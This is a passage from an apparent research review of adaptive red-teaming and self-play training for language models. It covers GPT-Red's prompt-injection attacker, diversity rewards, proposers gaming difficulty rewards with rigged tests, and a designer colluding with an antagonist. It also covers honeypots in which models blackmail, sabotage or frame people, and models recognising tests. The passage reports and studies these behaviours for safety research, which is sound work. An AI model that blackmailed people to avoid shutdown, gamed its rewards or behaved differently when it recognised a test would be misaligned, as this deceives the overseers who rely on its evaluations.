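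In November 2026 another Microsoft researcher reproduced the loss of diversity with different models. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the average distance between numerical representations of attacks written for the same request. After 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, this distance had fallen by 37% to 39% in the three runs. The attackers' first attempts succeeded on 58% to 85% of requests, up from 4% or less. Framing the request as fiction or a hypothetical accounted for 14% of successes in the first three updates and 63% in the last three.

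In two runs, the spread of attacks rose well above its starting point before narrowing, and one run ended with its successful attacks divided among several strategies. Attacks also grew longer, and longer attacks tend to look more alike on this measure. Comparing attacks of similar length reduced the measured loss of spread to between 28% and 32%.

To test whether the adapting defender causes the narrowing, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) compared a run in which the defender learned with one in which it stayed fixed. After 12 updates, the attacker retained 50% of its original spread against the fixed defender and 89% against the learning one. After 24 updates, the figures were 52% and 55%. Updating the defender therefore seems to have delayed the narrowing without preventing it.

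Near the end of the run with a learning defender, 83% to 88% of training attacks began with the same four words. Attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for the others, much like the two methods in the invented example. Tava attributes the narrowing mainly to a reward that counts only success, helped by some attacks working better than others at the start. The records fit this explanation, but no run tested it directly by changing the reward.

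The experiment had only one run of each kind, and two runs with identical settings had already diverged by the second update. The defender's updates were also small, about 12 training steps each, and attacks on it succeeded more often as training went on. A defender that improved as quickly as its attacker might have forced the attacker to change methods. But Bullwinkel and colleagues' defender did far better against its attacker, and that attacker also narrowed its range of methods.

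### GPT-Red and many opponents

OpenAI tried the loop on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (July 2026) describes an attacker of the same name, built from the language model GPT-5.5, that learned mainly to carry out prompt injections. Its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model, which makes it the largest safety training run published so far. Each round of the basic method has five steps:

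1. The system picks a task, a defender and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as one email or web page.
2. The attacker gets a goal, such as making the defender leak private data. It can try drafts on the defender, see how the defender responds and revise them.
3. The attacker submits a final version, and automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules.
4. The defender carries on with its task with the attack in place. It earns reward for ignoring the attack and finishing the task, while the attacker earns reward for achieving its goal.
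5. Training updates both models.

In smaller controlled experiments, OpenAI compared defenders trained against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model given a prompt, a fixed model that could also revise its drafts, and a model that learned alongside the defender. The defender trained against the learning attacker was the most robust on held-out tests. That attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist a method, then recovered as the attacker found another. Later attackers beat earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, so they weren't just cycling through the same methods.

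Training only the attacker worked less well. The attacker became good at beating the defender it had trained against, but it did worse against others and was more likely to settle on a few methods. Training both sides with only one defender often narrowed the attacker's methods too. When there were many defenders, robust to different attacks, no single method worked on all of them, so the attacker had an incentive to probe each one for its own weakness. OpenAI gives no figures for either comparison, but it does show that when one attacker trained against nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others.

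The attacker found tailored attacks even though those nine defenders were frozen. This suggests that having different opponents matters even when they don't learn. It also fits Tava's result, where updating a single defender only delayed the narrowing.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The team ranked one set of attacks by how often they succeeded, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. It also reserved entire datasets for testing, along with all agentic coding, in which a model works with files and software tools. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in these tests. It resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, although the models differ in much more than this training.

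Two further tests used the setting of a 2025 public contest in prompt injection. GPT-5.6 resisted all the attacks that people had written for the contest; one apparent success was a grading error. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks in the same setting and could revise them against GPT-5.6, fewer than 4% succeeded. This is a strong result, because GPT-Red had found more working attacks than the human contestants when both targeted GPT-5.1. But GPT-Red had also generated the training attacks. The human attacks came from outside this training loop, but they were written to beat older models.

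### Rewarding variety and replaying old attacks

*DACE* changes the reward and also gives the defender a memory. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, sort attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of attack, giving 120 cells. The attacker names the cell it is aiming for and earns extra reward for attacks that make an archive of earlier ones more even:

$$R_{\text{div}}(x)=\max\left(0,\;\frac{H(p_{+x})-H(p)}{\max_b\,[H(p_{+b})-H(p)]}\right)$$

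Here p is the distribution of archived attacks over the cells, and p₊ₓ is the distribution after adding attack x. H is the entropy, which is highest when every cell holds the same number of attacks. The denominator is the largest increase in entropy that adding one attack to any cell b could produce. Without it, the reward would shrink towards zero as the archive grew.

Suppose there were only three cells, holding 80, 15 and 5 attacks. A new attack would earn the full reward of 1 in the smallest cell, 0.55 in the middle cell and nothing in the largest. Rewording an attack earns nothing extra unless it moves the attack to a less crowded cell. A failed attack still earns half of this reward, so the attacker has a reason to practise unfamiliar methods before they work.

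DACE keeps a memory of successful attacks because the defender may forget how to resist old attacks while it trains on new ones. For each attack, it stores the number of successes, s, including the first, and the number of failures, f. It estimates the chance that the attack still works as (1 + s)/(2 + s + f). A new entry has one success and no failures, so its estimate starts at 67%. Both counts shrink by 10% each round because evidence about an older defender goes out of date. If the attack then fails once, the estimate drops to 49%, which is still too high for removal. The defender mostly replays attacks with high estimates, but the selection is partly random so that uncertain ones are also retried.

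Yu and colleagues compare DACE with MAGIC, the earlier co-training method they built it on. In the last 15 training steps, DACE's attacker used 88% of the cells and MAGIC's used 46%. The two differed much less in evenness. DACE's entropy of 3.46 is equivalent to using 32 cells equally, and MAGIC's 3.38 is equivalent to using 29. DACE's attacker tried many more strategies but seldom used most of them. The archive was more even, equivalent to about 74 equally filled cells, so replaying attacks from it could give the defender more variety than the attacker was currently producing.

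DACE's attacker also kept improving. Its average success rate against four models it hadn't trained on rose from 63% at step 150 to 68% at step 300. MAGIC's attacker collapsed to a narrow range of attacks, and its success rate fell from 44% to 14%, below that of the untrained model.

The defender benefited, but unevenly. Yu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B against five existing attack programs that weren't used in training. Replacing MAGIC with DACE cut the attack success rate from 25% to 18% for PAIR and from 55% to 43% for AutoDAN-Turbo, but only from 36% to 33% for TAP. The hand-written DAN jailbreaks succeeded 0.6% of the time with DACE and 4.3% with MAGIC. Because the rate was low even with MAGIC, narrow attacks alone are less likely to explain why Bullwinkel and colleagues' defender did so badly on DAN, although the two teams' tests aren't identical.

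Every attack in the grid is a single message. An attacker that could spread its request over a conversation and try ten strategies succeeded on 79% of requests against the DACE defender, compared with 85% against MAGIC and 95% against the original model. A diversity reward can encourage the attacker to fill the cells its designers thought of, but it doesn't reward inventing kinds of attack outside the grid.

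### Comparing the settings

These experiments differ in ways that make their headline results hard to compare:

| | Go, nine rounds | Bullwinkel and colleagues | GPT-Red and GPT-5.6 | DACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents for the attacker | One | One | Many | One |
| Old attacks in the defender's training | All earlier rounds | Current attacks only | Stored attacks from GPT-Red | Replay of attacks likely to work |
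| Scale | 5,396 GPU-days | 7- and 14-billion-parameter models | Similar to reinforcement learning for a frontier model | 7- to 14-billion-parameter models |
| Hardest reported test | New attacker trained against the final defender | Hand-written jailbreaks | GPT-Red revising its attacks against GPT-5.6 | Existing attack programs, including multi-turn ones |
| Attack success | 81% at 512 visits | 24% | Under 4% | 10% to 43%, or 79% for multi-turn |

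Keeping data from earlier rounds seems to prevent defenders from forgetting how to counter old attacks. The final Go defender rarely lost to earlier attackers when it had enough search, and attacks from earlier rounds succeeded less than 2% of the time against later DACE defenders. But the Go defender still lost to new attackers even though it had kept the games from every round, so keeping old attacks isn't enough to protect against new ones.

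More opponents and a reward for variety address that second problem, and the evidence for both is encouraging but limited. OpenAI describes the effect of multiple defenders without measuring it, and DACE changes the reward and the memory together, so the effect of the reward can't be isolated. The amount of computation probably matters too. In Go, finding attacks took far more computation than learning to resist them, and OpenAI's investment in the attacker makes sense if the same is true of language models.

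Only the Go experiment includes a full retrained-attacker test, in which a new attacker is trained against the finished defender. If Tseng and colleagues had tested only the earlier attackers, they would have seen the defender win almost every time. GPT-Red's test is harder than a test against only earlier attackers because GPT-Red can revise its attacks in response to GPT-5.6, but it still uses skills it learned against other defenders. The closest equivalent to the Go test would be to train a new attacker only against GPT-5.6, perhaps with a few percent of that model's training compute.

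## What goes wrong when a model invents its own training problems?

An attacker's reward can be its number of successful attacks, because each one exposes a mistake. A model that writes practice problems needs a different reward, because a model training on those problems learns nothing from one that nobody can solve.

The proposer might write a short program and an input, and the solver makes several attempts to predict what the program prints. Where possible, a *verifier* such as a Python interpreter supplies the true answer. Reinforcement learning, usually GRPO, then updates both roles, which are often one language model with two prompts. Nobody has to write or label the problems, and they can get harder as the solver improves. But the proposer largely decides what the task is, whereas self-play in Go has fixed rules and a definite winner.

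### Rewarding difficulty

The obvious way to judge a problem is by its *solve rate* s, the fraction of the solver's attempts that succeed. A reward of 1 − s favours hard problems, but it is highest when every attempt fails. The model that invents the problems can therefore get the full reward by asking for the output of a program that prints a random number, or by recording a wrong answer to an easy question.

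*Absolute Zero* therefore gives no reward for problems that the solver never solves. If each of eight attempts has a chance p of success, the proposer's expected reward becomes

$$(1-p)-(1-p)^8$$

The first term is the average of 1 − s, and the second removes the reward when all eight attempts fail. A nearly impossible problem, with p at 0.01, now gets an average reward of only 0.07. The average reward peaks at 0.65, when p is about 0.26.

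Problems of medium difficulty help because GRPO learns by comparing attempts at the same problem, which gives it nothing to learn from when all attempts fail or all succeed. In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained small models to use software tools. Their proposer earned the full difficulty reward for solve rates between 25% and 75%, less outside that range, and nothing if all eight attempts failed. The average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on five benchmarks rose from 24.9% to 47.8%. It reached 43.5% without the difficulty reward and 41.7% with a proposer that didn't learn. Training the same model on the best of four human-curated datasets gave 46.1%. Gains for the smaller models levelled off around the third round.

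A middling solve rate doesn't guarantee that a problem is useful. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *INFUSER* that a question can be difficult because it is badly worded or has a wrong reference answer. If a question has two equally reasonable readings and the recorded answer fits only one, the solver will be right about half the time, however good it gets. Document retrieval has a similar problem with false negatives, which are relevant documents labelled as irrelevant.

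The risk is greater without a verifier. R-Zero, a 2025 system, rewards the proposer most when half the solver's attempts succeed, and it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) cites the R-Zero developers' finding that the accuracy of these answers fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds, after which the model got worse. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tracked R-Zero's questions during training. A measure of the variety of word pairs fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps, then recovered, mainly because the questions had become extremely long. The questions also became harder, which Yu and colleagues attribute mostly to their length rather than to a need for deeper reasoning.

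Even well-formed problems of the right difficulty can be too similar. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a proposer to write coding puzzles that a small model would solve one to three times in eight attempts. To save time, they replaced the solver during training with a classifier that predicted whether a puzzle fell in this range. The share of puzzles in the range rose from 10.1% to 20.0%, but about 74% of puzzles concerned one topic, sorting order. Before training, the most common topic had accounted for 32%. When they used the lower of two classifiers' scores as the reward, the most common topic still accounted for 69% of puzzles, and the share in the target range fell to 17.3%.

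Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, argue that over long runs the proposer learns to write artificially complicated problems that don't help the solver. They worked on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. To address this, they give the model a third role, the guide, which scores each problem on how clean and natural it is and how relevant to the theorems the solver has yet to prove. After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model had solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each.

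### Regret in generated environments

Researchers faced the same difficulty earlier, when they trained game-playing agents on automatically generated levels. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced PAIRED, which trains two agents on each level. The *protagonist* is the agent that the researchers want to improve, and the *antagonist* is there for comparison. The level designer's reward is an estimate of the protagonist's *regret*, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible play:

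$$\text{regret}(\theta)=U_\theta(\pi_A)-U_\theta(\pi_P)$$

Here θ is the level, and U is the average score of the antagonist's policy π_A or the protagonist's policy π_P. If a wall blocks the only route to the goal, both agents score 0 and the designer's reward is 0. If the antagonist succeeds 90% of the time and the protagonist 20%, the reward is 0.7. The designer therefore has no incentive to build impossible levels, as *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) explains. According to *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), regret also favours the simplest levels that the agent can't yet solve.

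The estimate is only as good as the antagonist, and the designer can exploit that. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an attempt to use PAIRED in robotics, where the designer could change a joint's resistance while an agent was moving. The designer was supposed to test both agents fairly, but it got more reward by helping the antagonist, so the designer and antagonist learned to collude.

Even exact regret can be high when the agent has nothing left to learn. Suppose a goal lies behind one of two identical doors and the agent may open only one. The best policy for each level opens the right door every time, but an agent that can't see the goal succeeds half the time, so its regret stays at 0.5. A designer that maximises regret would keep producing such levels and ignore ordinary mazes on which the agent's regret is 0.3 but could fall to zero. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment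 Design* (2024) calls this *regret stagnation*.

*PACE* (2026) describes another approach, which drops the antagonist and replays stored levels that seem to have high learning potential. These levels originally came from random search, which seldom finds suitable ones when many features can vary.

### With and without a filter

All these methods try to improve the proposer's reward. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survive or Collapse* that which problems enter the training data matters more. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to write short Python programs and predict their output. A filter admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice.

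The team varied three things. The filter was either on or off. The solver was rewarded either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its own other answers. The proposer's reward was always one minus the solve rate, but the solve rate was measured against either the true output or the proposer's claimed output. The table shows the solver's final accuracy. Accuracy started at 0.14 on Python and at 0.53 on the much simpler control language in the last column.

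| Proposer's reference | Solver's reward | Filter | Python | Control language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed output | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
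| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, models learned in every run with the filter and collapsed in every run without it. The models trained without it also got worse at the related tasks of writing code and finding an input that produces a given output.

Under the agreement reward, the solver gives 16 answers to each problem, and each answer earns the fraction of the 16 that match it. If nine answers share one mistake and the other seven are correct, the wrong ones earn 0.56 and the correct ones 0.44, so training makes the mistake more common. Once all 16 agree, each earns 1 even if they are wrong, which leaves GRPO with no reward differences to train on. Without the filter, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy reached about 1.0, its maximum, within roughly 200 steps.

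More surprisingly, the agreement reward worked with the filter on. Presumably, correct reasoning about a clean program leads to one answer while mistakes lead to many different ones, so the most common answer is often right even when most answers are wrong.

The solvers rewarded for true outputs collapsed for another reason. The proposer began writing programs whose output depended on details like the order in which Python stored a set. The unfiltered data could also include programs that crashed, which have no true output. Grading on the true answer doesn't mean much for either kind of program.

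### What the control language shows

Pu and colleagues built the control language to rule out these complications. It has 15 operators and two integer variables, and every valid expression gives exactly one integer. Without the filter, solvers rewarded for agreement still fell below their starting accuracy, so ambiguous programs can't be the only cause of collapse. But solvers graded on true answers ended at 0.50 and 0.58, close to where they started.

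This weakens the claim that filtering is decisive whatever the reward. Where every problem had a definite answer, grading on that answer was enough to prevent collapse. Pu and colleagues reply that the language itself then acts as the filter. That is reasonable, but it means the deciding factor is having well-defined answers, however one gets them. The filter may still have helped the solvers learn, since those with it scored 0.60 to 0.63, but this evidence is weak because the test had 150 problems, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.04.

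Pu and colleagues also found that better-formed problems sped up the collapse. Among unfiltered Python runs with the agreement reward, the solver collapsed sooner when the true output determined the proposer's reward. They explain that such a proposer writes cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers become unanimous sooner. The solver's reward does not depend on whether the unanimous answer is right. With the filter on, the same pair of rewards gave an accuracy of 0.67.

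The explanation is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with their other claim that agreement is easiest on ambiguous programs. In the control language, the solver whose proposer used true outputs also ended with higher accuracy (0.38 compared with 0.18). Better-formed problems may therefore speed up collapse in some settings without making the final result worse.

### Leaky filters

In another test, the filter let through a fraction of the programs that should have failed it. With a 5% leak, the gap between agreement and true accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Accuracy was still 0.651 with a 20% leak, but dropped to 0.004 with a 40% leak. This collapse was not visible in a combined score that included other tasks, which stayed slightly above its starting value even with the 40% leak.

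Pu and colleagues also ran 150 steps with a strict filter before introducing a 5% leak. Accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 without the leak. The late leak did much more harm than a leak of the same size from the start, which is odd, and the difference may partly reflect variation between runs.

Even with a strict filter, the solver eventually stops improving. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems entered the training data. The solver learned quickly from new problems until about step 160, then more slowly from old ones until it stopped improving at about step 440.

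### A proposer that can write its own tests

A filter for repeatable outputs works well when the proposer writes small programs. A proposer with more freedom could get around it. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter model plant bugs in real software projects and then repair them. As proposer, it removed code or undid old changes, chose tests that detected the damage, and weakened the project's tests to hide the bug. As solver, it saw the original versions of those tests and had to make them pass. Automatic checks confirmed that the tests passed before the bug and that some failed afterwards, and that every changed file contributed to a failure. A valid bug earned the proposer

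$$r=\begin{cases}-0.8 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\ 1-1.8\,s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and an invalid one earned −1.

Wei and colleagues show that a capable enough proposer could earn close to its maximum reward whatever the solver did. It could write a test that passes at random about 20% of the time, which is close to the ideal solve rate when the solver makes eight attempts. Requiring repeatable results wouldn't stop this, because the test could compute its "random" result from the text of the solver's code. The same code would always get the same result, but different repairs would pass or fail by chance. The test could also make an exception for the original code, so that it passed the first check. If the proposer couldn't change the tests, it could put the random failure in the program itself and scramble the rest of the code so that the solver couldn't find it.

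A proposer with fewer options could still choose one narrow kind of problem and adjust its difficulty. It might set multiplications with longer and longer numbers, or join several moderately hard tasks and require the solver to complete them all. If the solver gets each task right 75% of the time, a chain of five has a solve rate of 24%. When the solver improves to 90%, a chain of thirteen has a solve rate of 25%, so the proposer can keep its reward by lengthening the chain without giving the solver anything new to practise.

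Wei and colleagues present these strategies as theoretical. They recommend basing problems on large amounts of varied real code, and stopping self-play before the proposer moves far from its original instructions. They observed a more ordinary failure, in which the model made trivial one-line changes when the prompt simply asked for bugs. The best results came from mixing bugs made by removing code with bugs made by undoing old changes.

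### Measured gains

The software model's score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. Both benchmarks use real software problems described in words, and self-play never used such descriptions. The model also beat a copy trained on human-written problem descriptions and tests, so it must have learned something about repairing software in general.

The difficulty reward contributed little to this, since a proposer rewarded only for passing the automatic checks did almost as well. Wei and colleagues suggest that a single solve rate, estimated from eight attempts, gives the proposer too little information about what makes a good bug. The small effect contrasts with the 4.3 points that the difficulty reward added in Tool-R0, but it fits Pu and colleagues' emphasis on filtering. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) also reports better results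 when the reward combines validity, correctness and problem structure than when it depends on the solve rate.

Gains in general reasoning have been smaller. Yu and colleagues compared several methods on Qwen3-8B-Base, which averages 49.9 on nine benchmarks without further training. *Absolute Zero* raised this to 52.8 and R-Zero to 53.7. Their own method, R-Few, uses a small set of human-labelled questions. The proposer receives up to five of them as examples, and the solver also trains on the set. With about 11,600 of these questions, R-Few reached 56.7, slightly above the 56.0 of a model trained on the full collection of 232,000. The questions it generated also stayed about the same length during training. A small amount of outside data seems to prevent much of the drift that occurs when a model learns only from itself.

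### Disagreement between solvers

A single solver can give the same wrong answer every time, and a reward based on its uncertainty then scores the question as easy. Selvendran and Zhang added a reward for disagreement among three solvers. Two were copies of one Qwen model with different amounts of randomness in their answers, and the third was a Llama model. Each solver's most common answer counted as its vote. The extra reward was 0 if all three votes matched, 0.58 if two did and 1 if all were different.

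The resulting solver scored 1.34 points higher than R-Zero on average across three sets of competition mathematics problems, but 0.60 points lower on GSM8K, a set of simpler school problems. Selvendran and Zhang compared R-Zero after one round with a model that had an extra round of proposer training, which may explain some of the gain. They also tested only one round with the new reward, whereas R-Zero began to decline after three.

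Disagreement has the same weakness as a middling solve rate, because an ambiguous question can also divide the solvers. The average disagreement reward rose from 0.61 to 0.72 during training, which could reflect either better questions or more confusing ones.

### Rewarding improvement

A more direct approach is to reward the proposer for problems that make the solver better at other problems. SOAR, a method that *CompassPlay* (2026) describes, trains a copy of the solver on a group of proposed problems and measures how much its accuracy improves on a set of reference problems. This takes a lot of compute. In *CompassPlay*'s reconstruction of SOAR, 20 steps took 109 GPU-hours, while 200 steps of *CompassPlay*'s own method took 95.

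*CompassPlay* estimates the improvement without training a copy. Let g be the gradient of the solver's loss on a proposed problem and g_ref the gradient of its loss on the reference problems. A small training step of size η on the proposed problem lowers the reference loss by approximately

$$\eta\,\langle g,\,g_{\text{ref}}\rangle$$

This number is positive when learning the new problem also helps with the references. But it grows with the size of g, so a proposer could raise it without making the problem more relevant. The reward is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which depends only on their directions. Chen and colleagues use a similar score in *INFUSER*, but compare the reference gradient with the update the training algorithm would actually make.

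*CompassPlay* used 32 mathematics problems as references while the proposer and solver trained on coding problems. These are the average scores over the last quarter of training:

| Proposer's reward | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Difficulty | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| Gradient alignment | 58.4 | 50.4 |

The difficulty reward did no better on mathematics than giving the proposer no reward, although the version without a reward was run only once. Gradient alignment's advantage over difficulty is fairly clear on coding but less certain on mathematics, because the three runs there varied a good deal. Computing the gradients also takes time, and after 69 GPU-hours for each method the advantages were only 1.0 and 0.7 points.

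Chen and colleagues report that *INFUSER* produced larger gains over the untrained model, improving Qwen3-8B-Base by more than 20% (relative) on several difficult benchmarks. Its 8-billion-parameter proposer, which learned alongside the solver, also produced better training data for mathematics and coding than a fixed 32-billion-parameter proposer.

### Do the references become the next target?

In *CompassPlay*'s theorem-proving experiment, the proposer ended up mostly copying the theorems it was shown. It saw a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a new one, and it was rewarded for matching the gradient of the old theorem's proof. The easiest way to do that was to write the same theorem again. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible new theorems were near-copies of the ones the proposer had seen, compared with under 1% when the reward was for difficulty. Many were identical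 to the originals except for the names.

*CompassPlay* then multiplied the reward by one minus the overlap in wording between the two theorems. Near-copies fell below 0.5%, and the solver matched the difficulty method's 150-round total in 93 rounds, with 40% fewer GPU-hours. But by round 150 the totals were close, at 2,031 theorems against the difficulty method's 2,010, with only one run of each. Rewarding novelty alone gave worse results than rewarding difficulty, so the gradient score was useful too.

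An overlap penalty catches copied words, but a proposer might still earn a high reward by restating the same theorem in different terms. Hiding the references is safer. In the coding experiment, the proposer never saw the 32 mathematics problems, so it couldn't copy them. It could still learn from the reward which kinds of problem score well, and gradually specialise in what those 32 problems test.

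Scores on subjects the references don't cover are the best check on whether the proposer has become too narrow. *INFUSER* took its references from the science questions in the SuperGPQA benchmark, so a higher score on SuperGPQA could just reflect specialisation. But it also had the highest average among the methods compared in mathematics, medicine and coding, which suggests that the proposer hadn't become too narrow.

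*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) trains tutoring models with a reward based on how much a simulated student learns. It finds that this kind of reward can favour either teaching or telling the student the answer, depending on how one measures learning. It also warns that a tutor trained with a single unchanging student may adapt to that student's mistakes.

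## Does training on scenarios of misbehaviour change conduct elsewhere?

A Python interpreter can check what a program prints, but no comparable tool can check whether a model would stay honest when lying would help it. Developers therefore build *honeypots*, invented situations that tempt a model to deceive, sabotage or seek power. In one, an assistant that handles a company's email learns that the employee about to wipe the assistant is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Developers can use honeypots as tests, but they can also generate thousands of them and train the model on the replies in which it resists the temptation.

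A model that does better on honeypots after this training may have acquired a general disposition to behave well, or it may have learned to recognise honeypots and give the reply they call for. Similarly, one model trained to resist jailbreaks learned to refuse most requests set in fiction. Testing on new honeypots from the same generator can't distinguish between these explanations, so the evidence has to come from situations that look different.

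### Training on cases like the test

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) collected such evidence in *Teaching Claude Why*, a study at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Their main test averages how often a model misbehaves in three honeypots, scenarios where it can blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, Claude Opus 4 had earlier resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. The team also used a separate automated audit that covers many other kinds of misconduct.

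Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Both had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the scenarios, so the scenarios could not have appeared in their pretraining data.

The team first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the test, each giving an assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant didn't use the unethical method and trained Sonnet 4 on them. Sonnet 4's rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%, although every training example showed the right action in a very similar situation.

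Next, the team had Claude write replies under instructions to think carefully about its role, act openly and leave final decisions to people, then deleted those instructions before training. These replies more often explained why the unethical option was wrong, whereas the earlier ones had often just ignored it. Training on them cut the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of data cut it to about 1%.

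The audit showed no improvement to match the test result, which on its own would suggest that the problem was solved. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

Their released models show a similar pattern. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only ones that Anthropic ever trained on these synthetic honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5. (These two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.)

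### Advice, documents and stories

The most efficient training data, the *difficult advice* dataset, puts the user in the dilemma instead of Claude. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or getting around oversight, and asks Claude what to do. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants automated defences to act on more of the network without human approval, because attackers are exploiting the delay. Claude asks what caused an earlier automated outage and suggests allowing automation only for steps that are easy to reverse, rather than naming a new limit. Claude has no tools in these conversations, and nobody threatens to shut it down.

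Training on three million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour on the honeypots as much as training on 85 million tokens of honeypot data. The model trained on advice also did best on the audit's overall measure of misaligned behaviour.

Another approach used documents instead of conversations. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write imitation blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out in detail the values and behavior Anthropic intends for Claude. Claude also wrote stories about AIs behaving well. The researchers trained a base model, which had only learned to predict text so far, on this material and then on ordinary conversations. None of the stories was designed to target blackmail or the other honeypots.

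| Training data | Test | Before | After | Separate audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots, good actions only | Three honeypots | 22% | 15% | – |
| Honeypots, good actions with reasons (85 million tokens) | Three honeypots | 22% | about 1% | Not improved |
| Difficult advice (3 million tokens) | Three honeypots | 22% | about 1% | Improved |
| Constitution documents and stories | Blackmail only | 65% | 19% | Improved |

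The last row isn't directly comparable with the others because it starts from a different model, uses only one of the honeypots, and has a lighter version of the audit.

The documents were meant to correct what a model falls back on when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4 treated the honeypots as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction would. Almost all of its safety training had been chat without tools. As evidence, they report that Sonnet 4 sabotaged research considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests its good behaviour depended partly on the character it had learned to play.

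Even training on chat carried over a little further when the prompts were more varied. The team took ordinary harmful requests, left the users' words unchanged, and added more complicated instructions and descriptions of tools that were useless for the task. Training on a mix that included these prompts improved honeypot scores slightly faster than training on the plain ones.

### Which explanations remain?

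The advice result is hard to attribute to the model recognising honeypots, since the advice conversations don't have their structure. The amount of data can't explain it either, because the advice dataset was the much smaller of the two. The honeypot experiments also show that learning the right action isn't enough. The assistant resisted the temptation in the transcripts behind both the 15% and 3% results, so the difference must lie in the reasoning in its replies.

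These gains might also have disappeared in later training. To check, the team gave several versions of a Haiku-class model the same reinforcement learning for harmless behaviour. The versions first trained on constitution documents kept their lead throughout.

It is less certain that the advice worked *because* it was unlike the test. In the last step of producing the advice, Claude compared each reply with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the reply to fit better. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, barely below the untrained model's 22% and higher than the rate after training on the plainest honeypot data. The honeypot replies don't seem to have gone through the same rewriting. A cleaner comparison would be to rewrite both sets of replies in the same way and then run the audit on both models.

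The advice also resembled the test more in subject than in form. The team began producing it from a summary of the behaviour that worried them, which was a willingness to take extreme action for the model's own interests. The model might therefore have learned to deliberate carefully whenever it notices an ethical dilemma. This habit is useful and broader than recognising honeypots, but it would help less where the ethical problem is easy to overlook.

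Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training still often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The advice and the documents therefore look more like promising exceptions than a reliable method.

Training aimed at tests can still improve conduct outside them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods that improved scores on several safety benchmarks at once. The agents worked on ten failures, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. The best methods also reduced these failures on a benchmark that the agents hadn't optimised for, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Using several benchmarks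 probably helped, because a method that exploits the quirks of one gains little on the rest. But researchers already knew how to measure these failures, and the results are for the best methods found.

### When the model recognises a test

A model may recognise even a separate audit as a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that, in early 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could already recognise alignment tests and often understood their purpose. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that every model it studied distinguished internally between evaluation and real use in at least some layers. This ability seems to grow with model size.

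A little arithmetic shows why this complicates an improved score. Suppose a model recognises a share q of test scenarios, misbehaves at rate r in those, and misbehaves at rate u in the rest. The test then measures

$$m = q\,r + (1-q)\,u$$

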